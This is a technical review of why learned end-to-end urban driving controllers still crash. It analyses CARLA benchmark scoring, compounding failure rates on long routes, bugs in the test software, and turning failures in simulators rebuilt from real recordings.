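# Why learned urban driving systems still crash, and what evidence would justify deploying them

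## What an end-to-end driving controller is and how its crashes are counted

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs either a planned path or steering and speed commands. An early example, ALVINN (1988), used a small neural network to turn a camera image and laser range finder readings into a steering direction. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces the field from there to large networks that drive through city traffic among cyclists, pedestrians and signals. These networks still crash, and how often they appear to crash depends a good deal on what one counts.

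Much of the published research uses CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. It renders what a car's sensors would record, moves the other traffic, and logs every collision.

### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

TransFuser, a family of controllers from the University of Tübingen, is a convenient example because its code is public and its history is well documented. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called TransFuser++. This version receives a camera image 384 pixels high and 1024 wide, or just under 1.2 million numbers across the three colour channels. At the same moment, it receives a cloud of points from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It also receives a target point, a satellite-navigation position further along the route.

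The image and the point cloud go through separate stacks of pattern-detecting layers. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) connects the two stacks with attention, an operation that lets every region of one use information from every region of the other. The features for a crossing car can then depend on a traffic light far behind it. The output is a coarse grid covering the road as seen from above. The version in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) has 8 by 8 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers whose meaning no engineer assigned.

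The final part of the network takes the grid and the target point and produces a path and a speed. The path consists of ten checkpoints, one metre apart, starting 2.5 metres from the centre of the car. For the speed, the network assigns weights to eight values between 0 and 20 metres per second. If it puts a quarter of the weight on 0 and three quarters on 4 metres per second, the car's target speed is 3 metres per second.

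The remaining steps, repeated for each frame, are ordinary control engineering. The formula $d = 0.098v + 0.192$, with $v$ in km/h, gives how far ahead the car should aim in metres, which is about 5 metres at 50 km/h. The controller rounds this distance down to the nearest predicted checkpoint and turns the wheel to reduce the angle between the car's heading and the direction to that point. A separate rule compares target speed with current speed and sets the throttle and brake.

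Small choices in this chain change how often the car crashes. The 2022 TransFuser produced waypoints, which are positions to reach at fixed times, so they set both path and speed. When a cyclist might cut in, the waypoints fell between those for driving on and those for stopping, and the car slowed down. When Jaeger and his colleagues separated path from speed and used only the most probable speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. When they instead averaged the possible speeds, weighted by probability, collisions fell to 0.83 per kilometre.

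### Modular systems, and networks that keep some modules

A modular system splits the same job among separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (Zhang, Elmahgiubi et al., 2024) describes Kyber-E2E, a Huawei system that is modular despite its name and won a track of the 2023 CARLA challenge. One program draws boxes around traffic lights and signs in the camera frame. A second receives each cropped box with a written question, such as "What color is the traffic light?" A detector that combines camera and LiDAR lists the cars, bicycles and pedestrians nearby with their positions and sizes. A tracker links those detections over time to estimate speeds, and a simple rule extends each object's motion into the future. The planner then combines 11 candidate paths with 12 speed profiles, scores each of the 132 results on comfort,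 progress and distance to other objects, and passes the best one to the steering and speed controllers.

Engineers can inspect the data that passes between these programs, and they can replace a program's output with correct data. Zhang and colleagues did this using data from the simulator. A version with perfect perception scored 27.25 points out of 100. When they hid every object more than 32 metres away, the score fell to 7.76 and collisions with vehicles more than doubled, because at high closing speeds 32 metres leaves too little time to react. Giving the real system perfect traffic-sign information raised its score from 1.99 to 6.17. Its own sign reader had classified some green lights as red in bad weather, and the car waited until time ran out. These scores are averages over 20 routes in a noisy simulator, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

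Readable interfaces between programs lose information. A box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out whatever else the pixels contained, and errors add up from one program to the next. Engineers also tune each program for its own target, such as detection accuracy for a detector, which is only loosely related to safe driving. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or control action. Because the program is differentiable, training can trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and adjust all the stages together.

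That definition allows intermediate outputs, and many systems called end-to-end have them. UniAD, a widely used research controller, performs perception and prediction explicitly, but its stages pass learned features to one another and are trained jointly. TransFuser learns to output a depth map, a road map and boxes around other vehicles alongside its path. Those extra outputs improve the features during training and give engineers something to inspect, but the path is not computed from them. A map that shows a pedestrian in the right place is therefore weak evidence that the plan took the pedestrian into account. End-to-end systems can also include hand-written rules. In the 2022 TransFuser, a rule made the car creep forward for 1.5 seconds after it had stood still for 55 seconds, provided the LiDAR detected nothing directly ahead.

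### How the network learns

The learned rule that chooses the next action from the current observations is the policy. Most end-to-end policies come from imitation learning, in which training pushes the network to reproduce recorded driving. For the 2022 TransFuser the quantity to minimise was

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,w)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{4}\lVert \pi_t(x)-w_t\rVert_1\Big]$$

where $D$ is the recorded data, $x$ a sensor observation, $w_t$ the position the expert driver reached at step $t$, and $\pi_t(x)$ the position the network predicts. Collisions appear nowhere in this expression. A waypoint half a metre off costs the same whether the half metre holds empty road or a cyclist.

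The expert can be a human. In a simulator it is usually a privileged planner, a program that receives the true position of every object instead of sensor data. Zimmerlin and colleagues used a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite. It lays a path along the road, forecasts all other traffic two seconds ahead by assuming that everyone keeps doing what they are doing, and calculates a target speed with a standard car-following formula. It then simulates the car's motion at that speed. If the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's, the planner sets the target speed to zero. The network has to match this behaviour from cameras and LiDAR alone, even where the planner reacted to something the car's sensors could not detect.

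Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy drives, receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The objective therefore penalizes crashes directly, but the policy has to crash many times to learn, so nearly all such work stays in simulation. When Chen and colleagues revised their survey in August 2024, they knew of no controller trained end to end by reinforcement learning that performed as well as those trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning had worked better for policies with privileged information, or as a second stage after imitation.

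### Tests with and without consequences

An open-loop test compares a controller's plan with a recorded drive. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so a bad plan never puts the car in a bad position. In a closed-loop test, the controller drives, so if the car drifts slightly left, the next camera frame comes from further left.

Open-loop error and closed-loop success can rank controllers in opposite orders. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured both for several controllers in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, with planned positions an average of 0.73 metres from the recorded ones over two seconds, but it drove only 9.5% of the closed-loop routes without a fault. TCP-traj, a simpler controller, had an error of 1.70 metres and drove 26.8% without a fault. A very large open-loop error is still informative, since a network with no camera or LiDAR input was off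 by 3.64 metres and completed no route without a fault, but below that level open-loop error is a poor guide to crashes.

On real roads, systems also differ in who is responsible for catching mistakes. A supervised system (Level 2 on the standard scale of driving automation) requires a human to watch it at all times and correct its mistakes. A driverless system (Level 4) operates within stated limits of place and conditions, with no human responsible for taking over. The crash record of a supervised system therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the human.

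### The driving score

CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, ranks controllers by driving score, which is the mean of $R_i P_i$ over all routes. $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed, and $P_i$ is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction (a collision or traffic violation).

There are two penalty formulas in circulation. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies $P_i$ by a fixed factor. The current rules, in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, add up coefficients instead:

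$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ its coefficient.

| Infraction | Factor (2.0) | Coefficient (2.1) | Penalty after one infraction (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.588 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
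| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.800 |

The old and new rules give nearly the same penalty for a single infraction, but the results diverge as infractions accumulate. Ten vehicle collisions produce a penalty of 0.006 under the old rules and 0.125 under the new ones.

Competitors had found that they could score higher under the old formula by stopping early. Suppose a controller's infractions multiply its score by $I$ for every kilometre driven. On a route of $L$ kilometres, driving a fraction $x$ earns about $100\,x\,I^{xL}$ points, which peaks at $x = -1/(L \ln I)$. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $I = 0.43$ for their own controller on routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, so its expected score was highest if it stopped after about 1.2 kilometres. Making the car stop early raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10 with no change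 in how it drove. The CARLA Leaderboard switched to the additive formula in March 2025 for this reason. If infractions accumulate at a steady rate, the new score always rises with distance. The organisers advise against comparing scores across versions.

Bench2Drive (Jia et al.) keeps the older factors. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one difficult situation. Alongside the driving score, it reports a success rate, which is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

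The two numbers can leave very different impressions of the same driving. Take 100 completed routes, of which 87 are clean and 13 include one collision with another vehicle. The clean routes earn 100 points each and the others 60, so the driving score is

$$\frac{87\times 100 + 13\times 60}{100} = 94.8$$

although the car crashed on 13% of its trips. The current formula gives 94.6. Had all 13 collisions been with pedestrians, the score would still be 93.5.

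*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8% for its best controller on Bench2Drive. It attributes the gap to infractions near the end of a route, which it says lower the score only slightly once the car has covered most of the distance. That is true only of events that end the run, such as getting stuck, because a collision reduces the score for the whole route by the same factor wherever it happens. A simpler explanation is that failed routes typically lost points for a single infraction. They must have averaged about 64 points, roughly the score for completing a route with one collision or running one red light.

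*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) points out that success rate does not account for the severity of a failure. Missing a stop sign and hitting a pedestrian both count as failures, so a success rate of 87% does not by itself mean a crash rate of 13%.

### Per test, per mile, and by fault

Thirteen crashes on 100 routes of 150 metres each is 13 crashes in 15 kilometres, or about 1.4 per mile. This rate is not a forecast for public roads, because the designers put a hazard on every route. Bench2Drive gives five routes to each of 44 situations, so an ordinary lane change counts as much as a stream of emergency vehicles running a red light.

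To get from failures per test to crashes per mile one would need

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_s f_s\, q_s$$

where $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ occurs per mile and $q_s$ the chance that the controller crashes in it. The benchmark estimates only $q_s$, and only for simulated traffic. If situations like the tested ones came up once every 1,000 miles, a 13% crash rate would mean one crash in about 7,700 miles. At once every 10,000 miles it would be one in 77,000. The sum also has to include the situations that no designer thought of, and for those both terms are unknown.

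Chitta and colleagues also report infractions per kilometre in a simulator, dividing total infractions by total distance driven. They placed a vehicle at every spot where CARLA allows one and added staged hazards along the route, so their rate applies to that traffic. A per-mile rate from public roads likewise depends on the mix of motorway and city streets, on how minor a bump has to be before it goes unreported, and on whether a human was there to brake.

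Counting only at-fault crashes changes the numerator as well. Road investigators judge fault from evidence and traffic law. Some simulated benchmarks instead use a geometric rule, under which the controller is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision in an intersection or while straddling lanes. If a car brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind, the geometric rule does not count the crash as its fault. A controller can therefore have a low at-fault rate and a high crash rate. There is no fixed ratio between the two, because the share of crashes that other people cause varies with the traffic and with how predictably the controller drives.

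## How often the best systems fail in the CARLA simulator

CARLA comes with fictional maps, numbered from Town 1 upwards, in which researchers stage hazards called scenarios. For example, the car ahead brakes hard, a parked car blocks the lane, or an oncoming driver runs a red light. Three public tests use such scenarios on routes of very different lengths, and the best learned controllers do far worse on the longer routes.

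Bench2Drive has the shortest routes, at 150 metres with one scenario each. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres in Towns 1 to 6. Each has 5 to 21 scenarios, of seven types, among fast background traffic, according to *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for driving. The Town13 test has 20 routes averaging 12.39 kilometres, with roughly 100 scenarios per route and 38 types in all. Its rules bar controllers from training in that town, whereas controllers have trained in the towns used by the other two tests.

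### TransFuser v6 and its rivals

TransFuser v6, the successor to TransFuser++, achieved the Bench2Drive driving score of 95.2 discussed above. Its best version uses cameras with a 140-degree view, LiDAR and radar. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 73 hours of simulated driving and compared it with three other learned controllers. Two of these, SimLingo and HiP-AD, use only cameras, and SimLingo is built on a network that also handles language. They also included two privileged planners in the comparison, PDM-Lite and a modified version called LEAD, which reacts only to what the learned controller's sensors could plausibly detect.

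| Driver | Bench2Drive success rate | Bench2Drive driving score | Longest6 v2 driving score | Town13 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 | 86.8% | 95.2 | 62 | 3.5 |
| TransFuser++ | 67.3% | 83.5 | 23 | 1.1 |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 85.1 | 22 | – |
| HiP-AD | 69.1% | 86.8 | 7 | – |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 92.3% | 97.0 | 73 | 36.3 |
| LEAD (privileged) | 96.6% | 96.8 | 73 | – |

The Town13 scores in the table are for controllers that had not trained in that town.

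On Bench2Drive, TransFuser v6 fails about 29 of the 220 routes. PDM-Lite fails about 17 despite receiving the true position of everything around it, so perfect perception alone would not eliminate failures. On Longest6 v2, where both planners score only 73 out of a nominal maximum of 100, TransFuser v6 scores 62. On Town13, however, it scores about a tenth of what the planner does.

The LEAD planner's Bench2Drive success rate of 96.6% and driving score of 96.8 imply that its few failed routes averaged only about 6 points, compared with about 61 for PDM-Lite's. Either LEAD got stuck near the start of those routes or one of the figures is wrong. This makes the ten-point gap in success rate between TransFuser v6 and the LEAD planner, which taught it, less certain.

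In Town13, TransFuser v6 covered 39.7% of the average route. TransFuser++ covered 50.2% but scored lower because it accumulated more penalties. When Nguyen and colleagues also trained TransFuser v6 in Town13, it covered 71.8%, but its driving score rose only from 3.5 to 5.3. They also report a normalised score that adjusts the penalty for distance driven, which removes most of the reward for stopping early. Training in the town raised this score from 4.0 to 14.7, while the planner PDM-Lite reached 58.5. Unfamiliar streets therefore explain part of the gap, but TransFuser v6 remains far behind PDM-Lite even on streets it has trained on.

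### Claims of higher scores

*AlignDrive* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims the best result on Bench2Drive, the benchmark of Jia and colleagues, with a driving score of 89.07 and a success rate of 73.18%. The benchmark's public leaderboard also puts AlignDrive first, but only because TransFuser v6 does not appear on it.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported higher results, with a driving score of 97.71 and a success rate of 92.73%, slightly above PDM-Lite. The system adds driving skills to a learned controller, and the researchers developed those skills partly on the same routes. On Longest6 v2, which they kept out of development, the system scored 52, ten points below TransFuser v6.

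TransFuser v6 did worse on a different set of routes. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran it on 48 routes that test whether a car can keep to a requested speed. It completed only 58.3% of them without an infraction, but its driving score was 92.6, so the failed routes must have averaged about 82 points. Under the usual penalty factors, a route with a collision scores at most 65, so at most about half of the failures can have involved one. The drop in success rate does not show that the car crashed three times as often.

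### Ten hazards in a row

Some of the fall from short routes to long ones is simple arithmetic. If a controller passes each scenario with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, it passes all $n$ scenarios on a route with probability

$$P(\text{no failure}) = p^n, \qquad 0.868^{10} \approx 0.24$$

At its success rate, TransFuser v6 would complete about 24% of ten-scenario routes without a failure. It would be more likely than not to fail by the fifth scenario, and its chance of getting through 100 would be below one in a million. PDM-Lite would complete 45% of ten-scenario routes without a failure. To pass ten scenarios in a row 99% of the time, a controller would need to pass each one about 99.9% of the time.

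Bench2Drive can't confirm that outcomes are independent, because each of its routes has only one scenario. If the controller passed every scenario on daytime routes and failed every scenario on night routes, 86.8% of ten-scenario routes would be clean. If it instead always failed one particular scenario out of ten and passed each of the other nine 96.4% of the time, the average pass rate would still be 86.8%, but no route containing all ten would be clean. The measured average is therefore compatible with any share of clean ten-scenario routes between 0 and 86.8%.

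A crash can also leave the car badly placed for the next hazard. That lowers the driving score further but doesn't change the chance of a clean run, since the run has already failed.

Longest6 v2 offers a rough check. Its driving score multiplies penalties in the same way as Bench2Drive's. If one of its routes were equivalent to ten independent Bench2Drive routes laid end to end, the expected score would be

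$$100\left(\frac{S}{100}\right)^{10}$$

where $S$ is the Bench2Drive driving score. Ten is a convenient number within the range of 5 to 21 scenarios, and the formula treats unfinished routes only approximately. Applied to the scores that Nguyen and colleagues report, it gives the following.

| Driver | Bench2Drive | Calculated for Longest6 v2 | Reported on Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6, best version | 95.2 | 61 | 62 |
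| TransFuser v6, cameras only | 91.6 | 42 | 43 |
| TransFuser++ | 83.5 | 16 | 23 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 20 | 22 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 24 | 7 |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 74 | 73 |
| LEAD planner | 96.8 | 72 | 73 |

Five of the seven calculated scores are within two points of the reported ones. For other sensor arrangements of TransFuser v6, the reported scores are up to six points below the calculated ones. Still, most of these drivers score about as low on Longest6 v2 as one would expect if they faced Bench2Drive's difficulties ten times over.

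The same calculation doesn't match the results on Town13. With 100 scenarios per route, it predicts a driving score of 5 for PDM-Lite, which actually scored 36. Either the scenarios there are easier on average than Bench2Drive's or the failures are concentrated on certain routes, and either would contradict the assumptions behind the 24% figure. That figure illustrates how quickly failures accumulate, but it isn't a forecast for any particular long route.

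### Why HiP-AD falls from 86.8 to 7

HiP-AD is the clear exception in the table. Its Bench2Drive driving score of 86.8 is slightly above SimLingo's. Compounding alone would reduce that to about 24 on Longest6 v2, but HiP-AD scored 7. It covered 56% of the distance but kept only about an eighth of the points that distance would have earned, a loss equivalent to roughly four vehicle collisions per route.

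Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to long routes, on which a car is more likely to meet rare and difficult scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the long-route test having only seven types of scenario, compared with 44 in Bench2Drive. The lack of LiDAR doesn't convincingly explain the fall either, because SimLingo also uses only cameras and scores three times as high.

The training data are a likelier cause. Nguyen and colleagues note that HiP-AD learned from a different dataset, one optimised for Bench2Drive. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues list HiP-AD among the controllers trained on Bench2Drive's own demonstrations, 1,000 clips covering the same 44 types of scenario as the test. A controller trained mainly on short clips of the test's hazards may do well on 150-metre routes without learning to drive steadily for two kilometres.

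The driver in those clips, a privileged planner called Think2Drive that was trained by reinforcement learning, is also inconsistent. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran it three times through the same hard-braking scenario, its speed varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3.02 metres per second. PDM-Lite, the planner that SimLingo and TransFuser++ were trained to imitate, produced an identical speed profile each time. A model trained to imitate Think2Drive therefore gets conflicting examples of when to brake. Neither group retrained HiP-AD on other data, so the effect of the dataset is still an inference.

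ROSE-Drive shows a similar pattern. Compounding its Bench2Drive score of 97.71 over ten scenarios would give about 79 on Longest6 v2, but it scored 52. Here too, the developers had worked on the shorter test, Bench2Drive, and not on the longer one.

### Collisions per kilometre

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports the collisions of TransFuser++ separately from its other infractions. In three evaluations on the Town13 routes, the system drove an average of 97.9 kilometres each time and had 1.647 collisions per kilometre, or one every 607 metres. The routes contain about eight scenarios per kilometre, so it had roughly one collision for every five scenarios.

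They also break the rates down by what the car hit, and compare Town 13 with the official training routes in Town 12.

| Collisions per kilometre | Town 12 (used in training) | Town 13 (withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| With vehicles | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| With pedestrians | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The two Town 13 rates add up to 1.83, which is more than the overall rate of 1.647 even without counting collisions with fixed objects. Koran and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The rates may come from different runs, and they are best read as approximate.

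Vehicle collisions are about a third more frequent in the unfamiliar town, and pedestrian collisions are nearly seven times as frequent, though the pedestrian rates are based on few collisions. The towns also have different roads and routes, so this comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliarity less well than the one in which TransFuser v6 drove the same Town13 routes with and without training there.

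In both towns, collisions far outnumber red-light and stop-sign violations. Some of the other failures result from a crash, because a car that has hit something often stays stuck until the scenario times out, and the log then records a second infraction. Some collisions also happen on the stretches between staged hazards, and the tally counts these separately. A test with one hazard per short route largely leaves out those stretches.

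These rates are for the older controller, TransFuser++. TransFuser v6 probably collides less often, since its distance-adjusted penalty factor on the same routes is 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the older controller (1 would mean no infractions).

### Familiar towns and staged hazards

Controllers train in the same towns where Bench2Drive tests them, so Koran and colleagues describe it as more of a "training" benchmark. They compare it to a driverless service confined to a mapped area. A test on familiar streets is reasonable for a company that collects data in one city and operates only there, but it provides little evidence of how the service would perform in another city.

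Systems tested in familiar towns have not necessarily memorised the routes. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive, a newer release, has 220 new routes with the same 44 types of scenario. Huang and colleagues report that SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3% on the old routes to 70.5% on the new ones, and that TransFuser++'s rose from 67.3% to 70.0%. A third learned controller, AutoMoT, fell from 75.5% to 66.4%. The old routes did not inflate every system's results, but they may have inflated some. The comparison does not include TransFuser v6.

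Staged hazards raise the number of crashes per kilometre, but they can also make a controller look better than it is. Bench2Drive's training clips cover the same kinds of hazard as its test, so a controller can train on each kind beforehand. The Fail2Drive benchmark changes the hazards themselves, and its results appear below with the experiments on causes.

### Errors in the test software

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's own code sometimes overrides the steering of the controller being tested. Many controllers output a path, and the benchmark supplies a default program to turn that path into steering. The program calculates one angle towards a point about four metres along the path and another towards the navigation target. It uses the second angle if it is smaller or if the car has strayed too far from its path. In some scenarios,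 the navigation angle replaced the controller's steering in more than half of frames. This can hide a controller's drift or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

They switched this behaviour off for UniAD and for VAD, a controller of similar design, on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score stayed at about 52. A dummy driver that ignored all sensors, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the navigation target scored 48.6 on the same routes. A score of around 50 on this subset is therefore not evidence that a controller responds to traffic.

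The navigation target was also in the wrong place during testing. UniAD received targets a median of 64.6 metres ahead of the car, compared with 4.94 metres in the training data. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. These results cover ten routes, so a single route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. On all 220 routes, the corrected UniAD scored 37.6, compared with a published 45.8, so the effect is real but much smaller than it appears on the ten routes.

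The steering error doesn't affect the main result for TransFuser v6, because only two of the eight drivers in the study, UniAD and VAD, pass their paths to the default program. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check the other six for mismatched navigation targets.

Bench2Drive's comfort metric is calculated incorrectly for every driver. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk and turning rate stay within limits taken from human driving. But the code assumes ten measurements per second when CARLA records twenty, and it compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians. As a result, moving cars almost always fail, while a stationary car passes every segment. Across the eight drivers, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. A corrected version that counts distance instead of time reduced the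 correlation to 0.06. Comfort isn't part of the driving score or the success rate, so the error doesn't affect the failure rates above.

### How repeatable the scores are

The same study independently re-evaluated the released controllers on all 220 routes. TransFuser v6 had a success rate of 85.9%, close to the published 86.8%, and PDM-Lite had 91.2% instead of 92.3%. SimLingo's rate was higher than published, at 71.2% instead of 67.3%. A four-point difference between two controllers on Bench2Drive can therefore be no larger than the difference between two evaluations of the same controller.

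Chance alone could produce errors of that size. If we treat the 220 routes as a random sample of similar routes, a measured success rate of 86.8% has a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 91%. Longest6 v2 and Town13 have far fewer routes, although each involves more driving. TransFuser++ scored 23 on Longest6 v2, with a spread of 4 points among three networks trained the same way from different random starting points.

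Nguyen et al. and Huang et al. both report a driving score of 22 and a route completion of 70% for SimLingo on Longest6 v2. The later paper may simply have reused the earlier result.

TransFuser++ on Town13 is a worse case. Nguyen and colleagues report a driving score of 1.08, and Koran and colleagues report 4.44. The penalty formula probably accounts for much of the difference, since the first group multiplied penalties under the older rules and the second used additive rules. But the share of the route completed also differed, at 50% in one paper and 39% in the other, which the penalty formula cannot explain.

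## How they fail in simulators rebuilt from real drives

Controllers might fail in CARLA partly because its images look like a video game. HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey instead rebuild streets from recordings made by real cars. As a controller drives its own path through these scenes, the simulator renders what the cameras would see from each new position. Leading controllers often fail to turn corners in these simulators.

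### From a recording to a drivable scene

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, start with video from a real drive and represent the street as a large collection of coloured, semi-transparent blobs called 3D Gaussians. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. To compute a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and blends the blobs it meets, from front to back:

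$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel, so a blob behind opaque ones contributes almost nothing. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

A reconstruction that looks right from the recorded positions can still look wrong from others. Blobs on the road surface can sit at the wrong height and still look right from the original camera position, but the lane markings bend when the car moves sideways. Zhou and colleagues reduce this distortion by forcing neighbouring ground blobs to lie on a common plane. They also model vehicles separately so that the vehicles can move, and add cars reconstructed from photographs taken from all sides.

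During a drive, a separate program steers along each path the controller returns, and a model of the car's motion calculates the position used for the next images. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim uses the same kind of scene. Fitting the blobs to each recording takes a lot of computation, but *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that produces a scene for AlpaSim in a single pass, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

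The three test sets differ in length and traffic. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how controllers handle turns, describes them as follows.

| | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drives | 436 | 433 | 100 |
| Longest drive | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Other traffic | Often includes added vehicles, some of which attack | Repeats the recording | Does not react |

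Traffic that repeats a recording can't brake for the car under test, so on AlpaSim a cautious controller often gets hit from behind. HUGSIM instead adds vehicles in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers into the car under test. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives, which can't react to added vehicles, the replays scored 0.88 out of 1 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them. A HUGSIM score therefore depends mostly on how well a controller handles scripted cars, including some that steer into it in ways rarely seen on real roads.

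*Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a version of the DrivoR controller that receives no live camera images. On the HUGSIM scenes from one dataset, this version scored 32.2%, compared with 36.4% for the version with cameras. A score of about a third is therefore weak evidence that a controller responds to what is in front of it.

### Four seconds at a time

Developers mainly compare new controllers on NAVSIM, which also uses real recordings but never lets the controller drive. As *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the test, the controller receives up to 1.5 seconds of recorded history and plans eight positions over the next four seconds. The benchmark then calculates what would happen if the car followed the plan, and scores it as

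$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ is avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ staying on the drivable area, $EP$ progress, $TTC$ keeping enough time before a possible collision, and $C$ comfort. A plan that leaves the road scores zero. The test set has about 12,000 such samples, and each begins where a human driver actually was. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore classifies NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based scoring.

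In the second version of NAVSIM, the controller plans again using images rendered in advance from viewpoints near the human driver's position four seconds later. The controller still never sees a view that resulted from its own plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced this version, reports a strong correlation with closed-loop results for 83 planners on nuPlan. But nuPlan supplies the true positions of other vehicles and renders no camera images, so the correlation is weak evidence about controllers that drive from images.

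### Turning a corner

Gao and colleagues searched the recordings for ordinary left and right turns of about 90 degrees made by the human driver. They found 269 that could be driven in full: 57 in AlpaSim, 113 in Odyssey and 99 in HUGSIM. In HUGSIM, they ran each turn from eight slightly different starting positions.

The tests covered six released controllers. UniAD appeared in the CARLA results above. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are built on language models, and Alpamayo writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. DrivoR generates 64 candidate plans and picks one. WA-JEPA uses a prediction of the future scene to help it plan, and garage is related to TransFuser.

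Each controller is scored from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres past it. It fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision with another vehicle, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure, and the calculation excludes turns that end because of someone else's mistake.

| Controller | NAVSIM score (version 1) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
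|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replayed human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Gao and colleagues also scored AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage on 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees. Under a stricter rule that takes red lights into account, the four controllers' plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of the samples. In closed loop, they passed only 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the controller and the simulator.

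The NAVSIM samples are much easier than they sound. In about half of them the car is already turning when the controller takes over, and every controller tested continued the turn at least 99% of the time. Missing a turn also lowers the score only slightly, because a car that goes straight on at the start of a turn rarely leaves the road within four seconds. In one such sample, a plan that went straight scored 0.95 and one that turned scored 0.98.

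The human row is a replay of a recording, so it doesn't measure how well a person would drive in the simulator. It scores 100% on AlpaSim, as expected, because the scene comes from the same drive. On HUGSIM, all its failures are collisions with added vehicles. On Odyssey, the corner of the car went at most 0.78 metres past the mapped road surface, without touching anything. The replay does show that each turn was physically possible and that the scoring rule rejects few good turns.

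### What a failed turn looks like

At-fault collisions with other vehicles account for only about a tenth of the failed turns. Leaving the road accounts for 38% on AlpaSim, 39% on Odyssey and 48% on HUGSIM. In 95% of the departures from the road on HUGSIM, the car hits a fixed object, which can be a parked car. Together with the collisions with other vehicles, this means the car hits something in slightly more than half of the failed turns on HUGSIM.

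DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage have trouble with turns in particular. On Odyssey, they complete 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road. UniAD and AutoVLA have trouble with both, failing on a third or more of the straight stretches.

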